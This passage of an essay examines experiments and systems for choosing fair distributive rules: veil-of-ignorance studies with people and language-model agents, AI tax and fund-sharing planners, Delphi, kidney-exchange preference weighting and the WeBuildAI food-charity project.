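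This result does not clearly favour Rawls over the earlier experiment, in which his principle was the least popular, because participants had only two options and neither was a floor constraint. Someone who wanted a decent minimum and then as many trees as possible had to pick the nearer of two extremes. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such compromises. Their studies show that ignorance of one's position makes people more inclined to favour the worst-off. The earlier experiment shows how far groups go in that direction when they can choose a compromise.

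The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. Raters who didn't know which condition each person was in marked the answers that mentioned fairness, equality or equity. Such answers were more common behind the veil. In the first study, they accounted for 51% of the variation in choices made behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and even less for political views. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

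I would be tempted to accept this if the two measures were alike, but they aren't.

People explained their choice just after making it, so their explanations were likely to match it, whereas the risk questionnaire was not about the harvest. Weidinger and colleagues cite a cleaner test by Schildberg-Hörisch. In that test, people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, a difference that a wish for insurance alone would not produce.

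In the fourth study, people knew that the rest of their group were bots, and the veil still multiplied the odds of helping the worst-off by 4.5 (with a wide interval of 1.4 to 16.8). They had nobody else to be fair to, so self-protection or habit probably explains part of the effect. In the fifth, the researchers kept the bar charts of who would get what but renamed the options "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no statistically significant effect on the choice, although that study was about as large as the first. The words "most disadvantaged" seem to explain part of the effect that Rawls credited to ignorance.

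In all five studies, people set the rule and the machine applied it. The results therefore support this division of work, but they do not show whether a machine could have chosen the principle.

### After the veil lifts

Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people would stand by their choices once they knew their place. They gave everyone a new field at random, which meant that some people now stood to lose from their earlier choice, and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept to it after moving to a good field, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. People who had chosen the largest harvest were much less likely to keep to it after moving to a poor field, and the veil made little difference to them (29% with the veil, 33% without it).

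The veil therefore seems to make concern for the worst-off more durable, at least when people believe they are dealing with other people and can read what the principles mean. The fourth and fifth studies found no such effect. The extra round was also hypothetical, so it is a weak test of whether people would keep to their principles when doing so meant a real loss.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer set up a harder test with work and taxes. In each of three rounds, students corrected spelling mistakes in dense passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, earned money for each mistake they found, and paid tax to bring the lowest earners up to the floor. Some groups had chosen their principle unanimously and others by majority vote. In ten more groups, the experimenters imposed a floor constraint because earlier groups had chosen it most often.

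Frohlich and Oppenheimer report that students who received transfers worked harder afterwards if they had helped to choose the principle behind the transfers, but produced less if the experimenters had imposed it. This suggests that a rule imposed from outside, such as one set by a machine, can work worse even if the people bound by it would have chosen it themselves.

However, the groups with an imposed rule also had no discussion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of voting. If talking matters, a council could get the same benefit by debating a machine's proposal with residents before adopting it. An incident in a pilot session suggests that information matters too. One student who had found many mistakes saw that another had found none, and put down his pencil at the start of the next round. After a minute or so he realised that the other student was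 trying hard but couldn't spell, and he went back to work.

### Groups of language models

Deck and colleagues rebuilt the original experiment for AI agents. Each agent was a language model told to behave like a college student, with a limited memory and a bank balance that rose or fell during the experiment. The agents ranked the principles, practised, discussed them in turn for a limited number of rounds, and voted by secret ballot. The main version used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Other versions used three Chinese models, three other American models, or Gemini agents working in different languages.

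| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Floor constraint | Range constraint | No agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1992 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 | 34 |
| Main AI version | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 33 |
| Other US models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 33 |
| English-language agents | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Mandarin-language agents | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
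| Spanish-language agents | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 34 |

In the main version, the AI groups favoured the same principle as the human groups. Deck and colleagues add that 9% of the AI groups failed to settle on a principle, compared with 21% of the human groups. That comparison is unfair to the people, because all the human failures came from the Polish sessions that the experimenters cut short. The North American students always agreed, unlike the AI groups. Among the groups that agreed, 97% of the AI groups and 85% of the human groups chose a floor constraint, so the AI groups' choices were somewhat more uniform.

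The match doesn't show that the agents weighed the same considerations as the students. They may have recognised the veil of ignorance, or this experiment, which had been in print for over thirty years. As Deck and colleagues warn, even a perfect match with people's answers would not prove the rule morally sound.

The agents also had nothing to gain or lose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's case for calling the students impartial rests on incentives. Someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice she will get has a reason to cut it evenly, and the students had a similar reason because the slip in the bag decided their pay. An agent's bank balance buys nothing, and it has no place in society for the veil to hide. The incentive argument therefore gives no reason to presume that an agent's answer is impartial, although the answer may still be right, since an adviser with no stake can give good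 advice. Evidence of impartiality has to come from elsewhere, such as whether the answer stays the same when irrelevant details change.

On that test the agents did poorly. Of the 33 groups using Chinese models, 14 chose the highest minimum, compared with none using Gemini and 4 of 33 using the other American models. The experiment can't show that nationality was the cause, because each set had only three models, the models differed in size and purpose (one of the American ones was built for writing code), and the two American sets also differed from each other. Whatever the cause, a council's choice of supplier could decide whether the advice it bought was Rawls's answer or a compromise.

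The language of the instructions affected whether the agents reached agreement more than what they agreed on. Of the 34 Spanish-language groups, 15 reached no agreement, compared with 4 of the English-language groups, but 17 of the 19 Spanish-language groups that did agree chose a floor constraint. Deck and colleagues say that their study reveals little about the mechanism. An awkwardly translated instruction could have caused the difference as easily as something the models had learned from Spanish text.

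The design also left the agents less freedom than the students had. They couldn't propose new principles, and the software checked the amounts they gave for a floor or range. Deck and colleagues defend the first restriction by saying that no new principles emerged in the original study. The list of principles didn't grow, but they overlook the two Maryland groups that invented a formula for the floor. Their comparison also counts principles without comparing the levels of the floors, which varied widely among the students. The experiment shows which of four principles these agents choose, which is only part of setting a rule. The models date from 2025, and Deck and colleagues point out that such results can change whenever developers update the models.

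### Picking a fair division and producing one

It matters whether a model picks an answer or produces one. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide goods between people who valued them differently, and compared the results with the answers human participants gave in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe. One of their examples has three goods and two people, here called Anna and Ben. Anna values a painting at 45, a bicycle at 20 and a lamp at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

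| Aim | Anna gets | Ben gets | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Lamp | Painting | 35 | 35 |
| No envy | Painting | Bicycle | 45 | 40 |
| Highest minimum | Painting | Bicycle and lamp | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | Painting and lamp | Bicycle | 80 | 40 |

The first two divisions leave something unused. In the first, Anna and Ben are equally happy, but Anna would rather have Ben's painting. In the second, neither would swap, although Anna does slightly better. The third applies Rawls's maximin to goods, and the fourth is chosen without regard to how the value is shared. All four aims have serious defenders, so the example is a small version of the dispute over housing rules.

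People often chose the division that came closest to equal value, even when it had other drawbacks. The models rarely did, unless that division also left nobody envious. When there was also money to share out, people used it to make the shares more equal, but only GPT-4o of the four models did so to any real extent. On some problems with more goods, three of the models often gave answers that met no recognisable standard of fairness or efficiency. These answers look more like a failure to work out the consequences than a moral disagreement.

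When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of finished divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equality. So the same model could select one standard of fairness as best and still produce a division that broke it. The agents in the experiment with AI groups also chose from a menu, so their choices may not show what rules they would write. A model that selects a floor constraint from a list might still draft a benefit rule that distributes gains and losses differently. The four models are now old, and newer ones may well handle the arithmetic better, but an official would still need to check the draft itself as well as the stated principle.

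When the instructions didn't ask for fairness, the models also tended to maximise the total value, so a ministry that requested an "efficient" scheme might get Harsanyi's kind of answer without realising that it had chosen one. All four models' answers changed when the instructions cast the model as one of the people receiving goods, while people's answers showed no statistically significant change when they were in that position. The fact that a model has no use for the goods therefore does not guarantee that it will divide them impartially.

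### When people's answers change too

A defender of the machines can fairly reply that people are sensitive to wording too. More of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose the highest average when the booklet described payments as losses. The veil no longer had a clear effect on Weidinger and colleagues' participants when the descriptions of the principles were removed. If sensitivity to wording disqualifies a language model, it should also count against a committee. Councillors rarely see the same proposal worded in two ways before they vote.

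The difference between countries is harder to use in this way. Polish students wanted a floor nearly twice as high as North American students did, but they may have had different views about what a society owes its poorest members. A Polish parliament would have good reason to take Polish views into account, since Poles will live under its laws. When Gemini agents failed to agree in Spanish, no Spanish speaker had expressed a view. The agents also faced the same problem as the English-language ones, so the change of language gave them no new reason to disagree.

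A model working in Spanish may draw more on what Spanish speakers have written, and so represent them in a way. Deck and colleagues cite research by Leng in which a model showed more human-like aversion to losses in Spanish and French than in English and Chinese. But if language brings a culture's values with it, the model lacks the single impartial standpoint that Neuman hoped it might have. A city whose residents speak different languages needs one housing rule that doesn't depend on the language of the request.

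Models do have a practical advantage here, because experiments are easier to repeat with them than with people. Frohlich and Oppenheimer needed 98 sessions with students to find out how much their results depended on place, stakes and wording. Before its next meeting, a council could give several models the same description of its housing problem in several languages, describing the costs once as losses and once as forgone gains. If the recommended rule kept changing, councillors would know which question they still had to debate.

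## Simulations and games in which a machine designs the rule

In the experiments with language models, people wrote the principles and the models picked one. A machine can also search for a rule itself, by trying thousands of rules on simulated citizens and keeping the one that scores best. Researchers have done this with income tax and with the sharing of a common fund, and in both cases they decided how the rules would be scored.

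### Learning on two levels

A planner can't judge a new rule by how people behaved under the old one. Suppose a woman works ten hours a day if she keeps all her pay, and one hour less for every 10 percentage points of tax. At a rate of 20%, she works 8 hours and the state collects 1.6 hours' pay. If the planner raises the rate to 60% and measures revenue before the woman changes her hours, the state collects 4.8 hours' pay, and the planner concludes that a rate of 100% would raise even more. Once she has adjusted, she works 4 hours and the state collects 2.4 hours' pay. The rate that raises the most is 50%, which brings in 2.5 hours' pay.

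Two-level learning deals with this by letting both sides adapt. At the inner level, simulated citizens learn by trial and error how to do well under the current rule. At the outer level, a planner changes the rule and learns which changes raise its score. The method is unstable because each side adapts to the other while the other is changing. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by training the citizens first. They practised without taxes while the penalty for working rose gradually, then faced largely random tax rates. By the time the planner began to improve its own tax schedule, they had learned to respond to most schedules.

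### Taxing a village of builders

The main simulated world is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four citizens. They gather wood and stone, trade them, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as moving one square. Each citizen tries to end up with many coins after tax while spending little effort. Although nobody had programmed these occupations, the less skilled citizens learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

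Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The simulation then divides the revenue equally among the citizens. The planner's inputs are incomes, possessions and market prices, but not skill. Its score is total income multiplied by equality, where equality runs from 0 (one citizen has everything) to 1 (all have the same).

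Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. For each income level, the formula gives the tax rate on an extra coin as (1−*G*)/(1−*G*+*a*×*e*). *G* is the weight society puts on an extra coin for people above that income, *a* describes how incomes are spread around that level, and *e*, the elasticity, measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share they keep. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the rate is 26% with an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% with an elasticity of 3.

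Those two elasticities come from the study. A standard statistical estimate from the simulated incomes was 0.87, but the Saez formula scored best with an elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better-scoring value, so the comparison was fair to the formula in that respect. In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner and the formula produced almost the same tax schedule. In the building world, the planner beat the formula by 12% with four citizens and 8.6% with ten.

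The formula did worse partly because it treats each person's response to tax as separate from everyone else's. In the four-citizen world, only the best builder earned enough to reach the second-highest bracket. When that bracket's rate rose, she bought less wood and stone, their prices fell, and the poorest citizens earned less. The citizens also learned to avoid tax by bunching their income into some years. The planner still did better than the formula, which is evidence that this kind of search can handle side effects and avoidance that a formula leaves out.

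However, the planner had trained for a billion steps in the world where it was tested, and no finance ministry can do that. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first version of the work, also tested an AI tax policy on people recruited online. In simulation, the AI policy had balanced equality and productivity better than the Saez formula. With people, it did only about as well as the formula on that score, though it did better on a measure that favours people with low incomes.

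### What the score counts

The planner did not choose to multiply equality by income. The product is equivalent to a weighted sum of citizens' coins, with larger weights for poorer citizens, although it looks like an even compromise. With four citizens, a coin counts 2 if it belongs to the poorest, 1.33 if it belongs to the next poorest, 0.67 if it belongs to the third poorest, and nothing if it belongs to the richest. However many citizens there are, the richest person's coins count for nothing unless the planner taxes them and gives them to someone else.

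In the earlier example with three equal groups, the weights are 2, 1 and 0. Policy A (incomes of 10, 50 and 60) scores 70 and policy B (25, 35 and 45) scores 85, so the planner would choose B, while a planner maximising average income would choose A. These weights also differ from Rawls's maximin, under which incomes of 11, 12 and 12 would be better than policy A because the minimum is higher. The planner using the weights would still choose A, because those incomes score 34.

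The score also ignores effort, so a schedule that drove everyone to exhaustion for a few more coins would score higher. Zheng and colleagues tested another objective that subtracts each citizen's labour from the value of their coins, then adds up the results with more weight on people with low incomes. With ten citizens, the planner generally set lower rates when maximising equality times income than under this second objective. With four citizens, the schedules were similar.

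Changing the objective also changed which existing tax schedule scored higher. The Saez formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax on the objective that counts effort, but the federal schedule often won on equality times income. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes that the ranking depends on the chosen social welfare function.

The schedules are also hard to justify to taxpayers. In the four-citizen world, the highest rates applied to income between 39 and 160 coins. Zheng and colleagues say that these worlds are too complex for an intuitive explanation. If a citizen asked why she paid more tax on her 100th coin than on her 200th, she could be told only that this schedule had scored best.

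### A rule trained to win votes

If the difficulty is choosing an objective, people could vote on the rules instead. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner trained to find the rule that would win the most votes in a four-player game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the others received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the version. Players could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60%. A rule then divided the fund among them.

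Koster and colleagues took three rival rules from political philosophy. The "strict egalitarian" rule divides the fund equally. The "libertarian" rule gives each player back 1.6 times what they put in. The "liberal egalitarian" rule pays people according to the *fraction* of their coins they gave, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. The table shows how many coins each player would have at the end of the round if the poorer players had 2 coins each and gave them all.

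| Rule | Rich player, if he gives 5 | Rich player, if he gives nothing | Each poorer player, if he gives 5 | Each poorer player, if he gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Libertarian | 13.0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

The libertarian rule is the only one under which the rich player gains by contributing, but it does nothing for the other players. The liberal egalitarian rule is best for the poorer players as long as the rich player contributes, but it gives him a reason to stop. To be popular, a rule has to share his money without discouraging him from contributing.

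Training a planner directly on people would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues collected games played by about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate them. These simulated players predicted how much a person would give next and voted, as people tended to, for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they started with. The planner then played more than ten million games with them, adjusting its rule to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten the other rivals in a simulated tournament.

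Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the rule it found rewards people for the fraction they give, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half. It therefore favours the poorer players while punishing anyone, rich or poor, who lives off the others' contributions. Koster and colleagues then had new groups of people play under this rule and a rival, and vote on which to play again for money.

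| Coins per round | Vote for the machine's rule against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |
| All games | 66% | 61% | 55% |

The machine's rule beat every rival overall, but it lost to the liberal egalitarian rule when inequality was greatest. A society most needs a good rule for sharing in that case, so the overall figure of 55% makes the machine's rule look slightly better than it is.

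People did worse than the machine at the same task. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In the game with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the machine's rule won 63% of the votes. The human referees were too slow to reward poorer players who gave most of the little they had, and less willing than the machine to give the rich player a small share. They had practised for an hour at most, but they had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. This is good evidence that a machine can find a popular rule that people miss.

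### Three votes against one

Popularity is a weak test of justice here, because the players voted knowing how many coins they had, without a veil of ignorance. Their answers afterwards about which rule would benefit them predicted their votes far better than their answers about which was fairer. Votes, like the rankings in Arrow's theorem, also leave out how much each person stands to lose. A rule that gave three players one extra coin each and took ten from the fourth could win by three votes to one.

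In this game, the rich player had some protection because the others needed his money. Koster and colleagues trained another planner on simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. But when real people played under its rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost out. The rule trained on human behaviour was preferred by 57%. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would have no such protection. The rich player is more like Matthew the trumpeter, whose power to make trouble Rawls thought irrelevant to fairness.

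Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they do in real income distributions. That is a fair answer about rich and poor, but not about refugees competing with local families for housing. They also suggest adding constraints to the objective that protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities. This could work, but before the machine searched for a rule, people would have to decide which groups deserve protection and how much the majority should give up for them.

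They deny proposing "AI government". People would choose the rivals, inspect the result and decide whether to use it. To make inspection easier, they gave the planner no memory of earlier rounds, so its rule depends only on what each player has and gives in the current round. This is better than the unexplained tax schedule, but it was possible partly because the game was so simple.

### Later planners

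*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), written by members of both research teams, reviews later work. With one later method, researchers no longer have to choose the rivals. The method starts with a random rule, collects people's votes on two samples of it, trains simulated players on those votes, and uses them to improve the rule. New people then play under the improved version. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. Another project trained the planner slowly over many batches of simulated players who adapted quickly, and the planner's rule also worked with new human groups.

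Tacchetti and colleagues also discuss shared resources such as fish stocks, where each boat gains by catching more but all lose if the stock collapses. A planner could help by changing the incentives to cooperate. In one study of a two-player game with this kind of conflict, a planner that could pay or penalise simulated players began by rewarding cooperation. As cooperation spread, the rewards became expensive, and the planner switched to penalising those who refused. It arrived at this sequence without being told to, and a fisheries authority might find the sequence useful. But a fishing community would also have to decide who may fish at all, which the game did not cover.

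Developers could also use language models as citizens. Such a model could read a draft benefit rule and describe how a carer or a landlord might respond, including in ways that a grid of wood and stone doesn't allow. But the AI groups in Deck and colleagues' repeat of the veil experiment chose different principles depending on which models were in them. A planner trained on such citizens might learn a rule fitted to one company's model. To find out, researchers would have to test the finished rule on people, as Koster and colleagues did.

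### Too little data

In March 2020, a month before the first version of the AI Economist appeared, the economist Fernández-Villaverde gave several reasons to doubt that machine learning could make economic policy, including a shortage of data. By his rule of thumb, a complex neural network needs about ten million labelled examples. The United States had only 292 quarters of reliable national accounts from 1947 to the end of 2019, and many of them describe an economy that no longer exists. Waiting for more data will not help much, because old observations lose their value as new ones arrive.

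Simulation can make up for the shortage of data by generating more. Fernández-Villaverde accepts that this can work, and gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could practise on real games because the rules of Go are known exactly, whereas the designers of a simulated economy have to guess its rules. Zheng and colleagues adjusted their simulation until its spread of incomes roughly matched that of the United States in 2018, but many different economies could produce the same spread. They say that their results are not meant for any real economy.

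### People who respond to the rule

A more serious objection is the economist Robert Lucas's critique, known as the Lucas critique. People take current policy into account when they make decisions, so records of their old behaviour become misleading when the policy changes. Fernández-Villaverde explains this with his own flights from Philadelphia to Boston. If a business-class ticket was cheap enough, he bought one. Otherwise he bought an economy ticket and hoped for a free upgrade. An airline could learn from its records how customers like him responded to prices. But when it changed its rules to make an upgrade more likely for him, he became more willing to buy economy, and the airline could not tell from its old records how much more willing.

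The same would happen with housing. If a city gave priority to people in shelters, some of those sleeping on friends' sofas would move into shelters, and shelter records would no longer identify the same kind of person as before.

Zheng and colleagues say that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the simulated citizens adapt to each new tax. This is right within the simulation. Fernández-Villaverde himself says that economists can work out new responses if they have a model that spells out what people want, what they can do and what they know, and the AI Economist has such a model. But its designers had to assume how much the citizens dislike work and how quickly extra coins lose their appeal. The citizens also have only 50 possible actions, and they cannot emigrate, hide income, retire or vote the planner out. A tax that looks excellent in the simulation might fail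 where people can do these things.

Koster and colleagues' simulated players have the opposite weakness. They behave more like people, but they learned from people living under other rules, which is the problem Lucas warned about. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, since a planner needs good models of people to find a rule, but needs data on how people behave under that rule to build the models. The votes give an idea of the size of the error. In the most unequal game, the machine's rule got 51% of the simulated players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, but 44% of real people's votes.

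Repeated rounds with new people largely solve this problem for a game that takes half an hour, but they are much harder to arrange for a pension system. Fernández-Villaverde points out that a trial in one place can also miss effects that appear only when everyone is subject to the rule. If one coffee shop moves its fizzy drinks away from the till, its owner learns how the shop's sales change, but not how drink prices and the nation's diet would change if the government made every shop do the same. Simulating citizens who adapt therefore addresses the critique best where people have few options and a real trial is cheap, as in an online game, and least well for large permanent reforms.

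### What people know and don't tell

Fernández-Villaverde considers his last objection, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, the hardest to overcome. The knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, who may have no reason to reveal it. Fernández-Villaverde's example is the yearly teaching timetable in his own department. With about 32 teachers, finding the best timetable takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But the department doesn't know what each teacher would be willing to teach. He might not much mind teaching a large class on a new subject, which students would like, but he gets nothing for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on an old one. If the department offered more pay for unpopular courses, he would exaggerate how much he disliked them, and a faster computer would not change his incentive to do so.

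The AI Economist addresses part of this objection. Its planner has no data on how skilled the citizens are and has to set taxes for people who will use this to their advantage. But it has complete data on their earnings, and Koster and colleagues' planner has exact data on what each player has and gives, whereas real applicants for a housing grant can leave out a savings account or exaggerate a risk. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will train a future rule may try to influence it, and that the training is not guaranteed to withstand this. For example, a tenant might refuse a reasonable offer today so that the system learns to make better ones.

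Some rules do give people a reason to be honest. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the *second*-highest bid, a buyer who thinks a painting is worth £100 should bid £100. Bidding less won't lower the price she pays, but it may lose her the painting. Tacchetti and colleagues describe neural networks that rediscover the best auctions known and improve on them in cases that economists have not solved. So Hayek's objection doesn't prove that machines can never draw out private knowledge. But auctions work because bidders pay, and a city can't ask homeless people to bid for housing.

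Fernández-Villaverde thinks the simple legal and market rules he prefers emerged through a decentralised kind of reinforcement learning, as people kept what worked. That process also had an objective, roughly whatever suited those with enough power to keep a rule in force. Roman law, one of his examples, protected slavery for centuries.

His objections are strongest against a machine that would replace markets altogether. They are weaker against one that proposes an income tax, because some government has to set that tax, and its ministers have the same 292 quarters of data and the same evasive taxpayers. His objections also concern only what a rule will do, not the choice of score.

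### Limits of computation

Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, argues that some of these predictions may be impossible for any computer to make. A simulation of society has to run faster than society itself to be useful, and she doubts that anyone can compress the interactions of so many people into a program that fast. She also points out that a welfare measure may not determine whether one state of society is better than another, particularly when the economy could end up in several stable states or keeps moving in cycles. Without that comparison, a planner can't identify which policy maximises welfare.

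These arguments set a limit on perfect prediction, which a council rarely needs. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days although nobody can forecast a month ahead, and a simulation might show that a tax schedule encourages avoidance without predicting anyone's income in 2040. Devereaux's point about novelty is more damaging, because the set of things people can do grows as they invent new products, jobs and ways round the rules. Her example is ride-sharing and similar apps, which got round regulations written for older businesses. The citizens of the building world can never invent anything outside their 50 actions, so a rule trained there is never exposed to this kind of change.

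She stresses that human experts can't see past this barrier either. The barrier is also a problem for Rawls's original position, because people's sense of justice changes as they learn. She asks which version of a person should vote on a permanent agreement. If she is right, a housing rule should come with a date for reconsidering it, whether a council or a machine wrote it.

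## Systems that learn values from people's judgements and discussions

Researchers had to decide how to score a rule before the planners in the tax and sharing games could search for one. Some developers try to get the score from the public instead. They ask people for moral judgements, fit a system to the answers, and let the system judge cases nobody has considered yet. If this works, a machine could set rules by human values without having any of its own. Some methods ask people for judgements that take a few seconds, while others give them time to change their minds or object to what the machine has written.

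### Verdicts from a crowd

Delphi, released in 2021, was an early large-scale system of this kind. Its developers gathered 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations and trained a language model to predict them. On situations held back from training, Delphi gave the expected verdict 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model. It also adjusted its verdicts to small changes of context, judging it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child.

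*Can Machines Learn Morality?* presents Delphi's learning from common moral opinions as half of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Delphi lacks the other half, principles of justice by which it could reject some of those opinions. Its accuracy therefore measures agreement with the crowd, and a system that perfectly copied the crowd's prejudices would score 100%.

The public sent Delphi's website over four million queries. Delphi's developers called the results "surprisingly good, yet unsurprisingly biased" and acknowledged that its answers were also inconsistent. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat and colleagues, 2021) audited Delphi, objected to automating moral verdicts at all, and recommended that the field concentrate on transparency, democratic values and accountability. Delphi also mostly judged one act at a time, which is of little use for social policy. Housing a family and housing a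 pensioner are both good, but a city with one grant has to choose between them.

### Choosing between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses pairwise comparisons, in which people must choose between two options, in a problem where computers already help to allocate a scarce resource. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets can tie. Suppose two patients each have blood type B and a donor of type A, and a third has type A and a donor of type B. The third patient can swap with either of the others, so one of them will miss out.

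Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online which patient features an allocation policy should consider and which it should ignore. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider (the instructions had given it as an example), health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The researchers kept only these three features, leaving out whether a patient had dependents, which participants named 18 times. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy.

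The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method, turned these choices into scores. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability *p*/(*p*+*q*).

| Imaginary patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.103 |
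| 70, light drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, otherwise healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that people would choose the healthy 70-year-old light drinker over the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer about 66% of the time. The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more that patient's life should count. The top score is over four times the next one, but Freedman and colleagues do not infer that saving the first patient matters four times as much. They also had not asked anyone whether two favoured patients should come before three others. They therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants.

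In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the adapted one each found a match for about 62% of patients. The standard algorithm treated all eight types of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most favoured type nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced weights in the same order had almost no effect on the results.

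The study shows that a survey can change who receives a kidney, at least in simulation. But the researchers had set the most important rule, that more transplants always come first, and the public's judgements affected only the choices that rule left open. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a demonstration and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They also point out that medical training gives no special insight into how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

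### First answers and second thoughts

This method assumes that people have settled moral preferences that a survey can measure. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) by following 404 people through three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices between kidney patients described by eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other.

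Some people seemed to answer at random on close cases, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Others changed how they decided, for instance by considering fewer features as the sessions went on. For the least stable participants, systems trained to predict their answers had error rates 5–16% higher than for the most stable ones, and those errors grew over time.

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. That surely depends on why the answer changed. If a participant has thought harder about the case, her new answer should replace the old one, but if she was just tired, it shouldn't. A record of her choices looks the same either way, but interviews reveal more. In those reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about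 whether dependents should count. Others said they needed more information, which might alter their judgement.

Rawls wanted principles to fit people's *considered* judgements, the ones they reach in good conditions for thinking about justice, rather than those they make when rushed or upset. A system trained on people's first answers could apply to thousands of cases a view that those same people would have dropped after a minute's conversation. This is a serious objection to surveys of quick choices, but a method that lets people revise their answers can avoid much of it.

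### Models that vote for a food charity

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave people that opportunity. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Staff matched the donations by hand, often according to convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the food. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time but favours wealthier areas, where many donors are. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more evenly, which required deciding how much extra driving to accept.

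The 23 participants were staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the organisations that received the food. Each first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients while thinking aloud. The descriptions included travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A learning system fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and 13 of them later made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain their models. Finally, they compared the decisions of the trained model and the written rule and picked the one that represented them better. Lee and colleagues designed this process to help people reach Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

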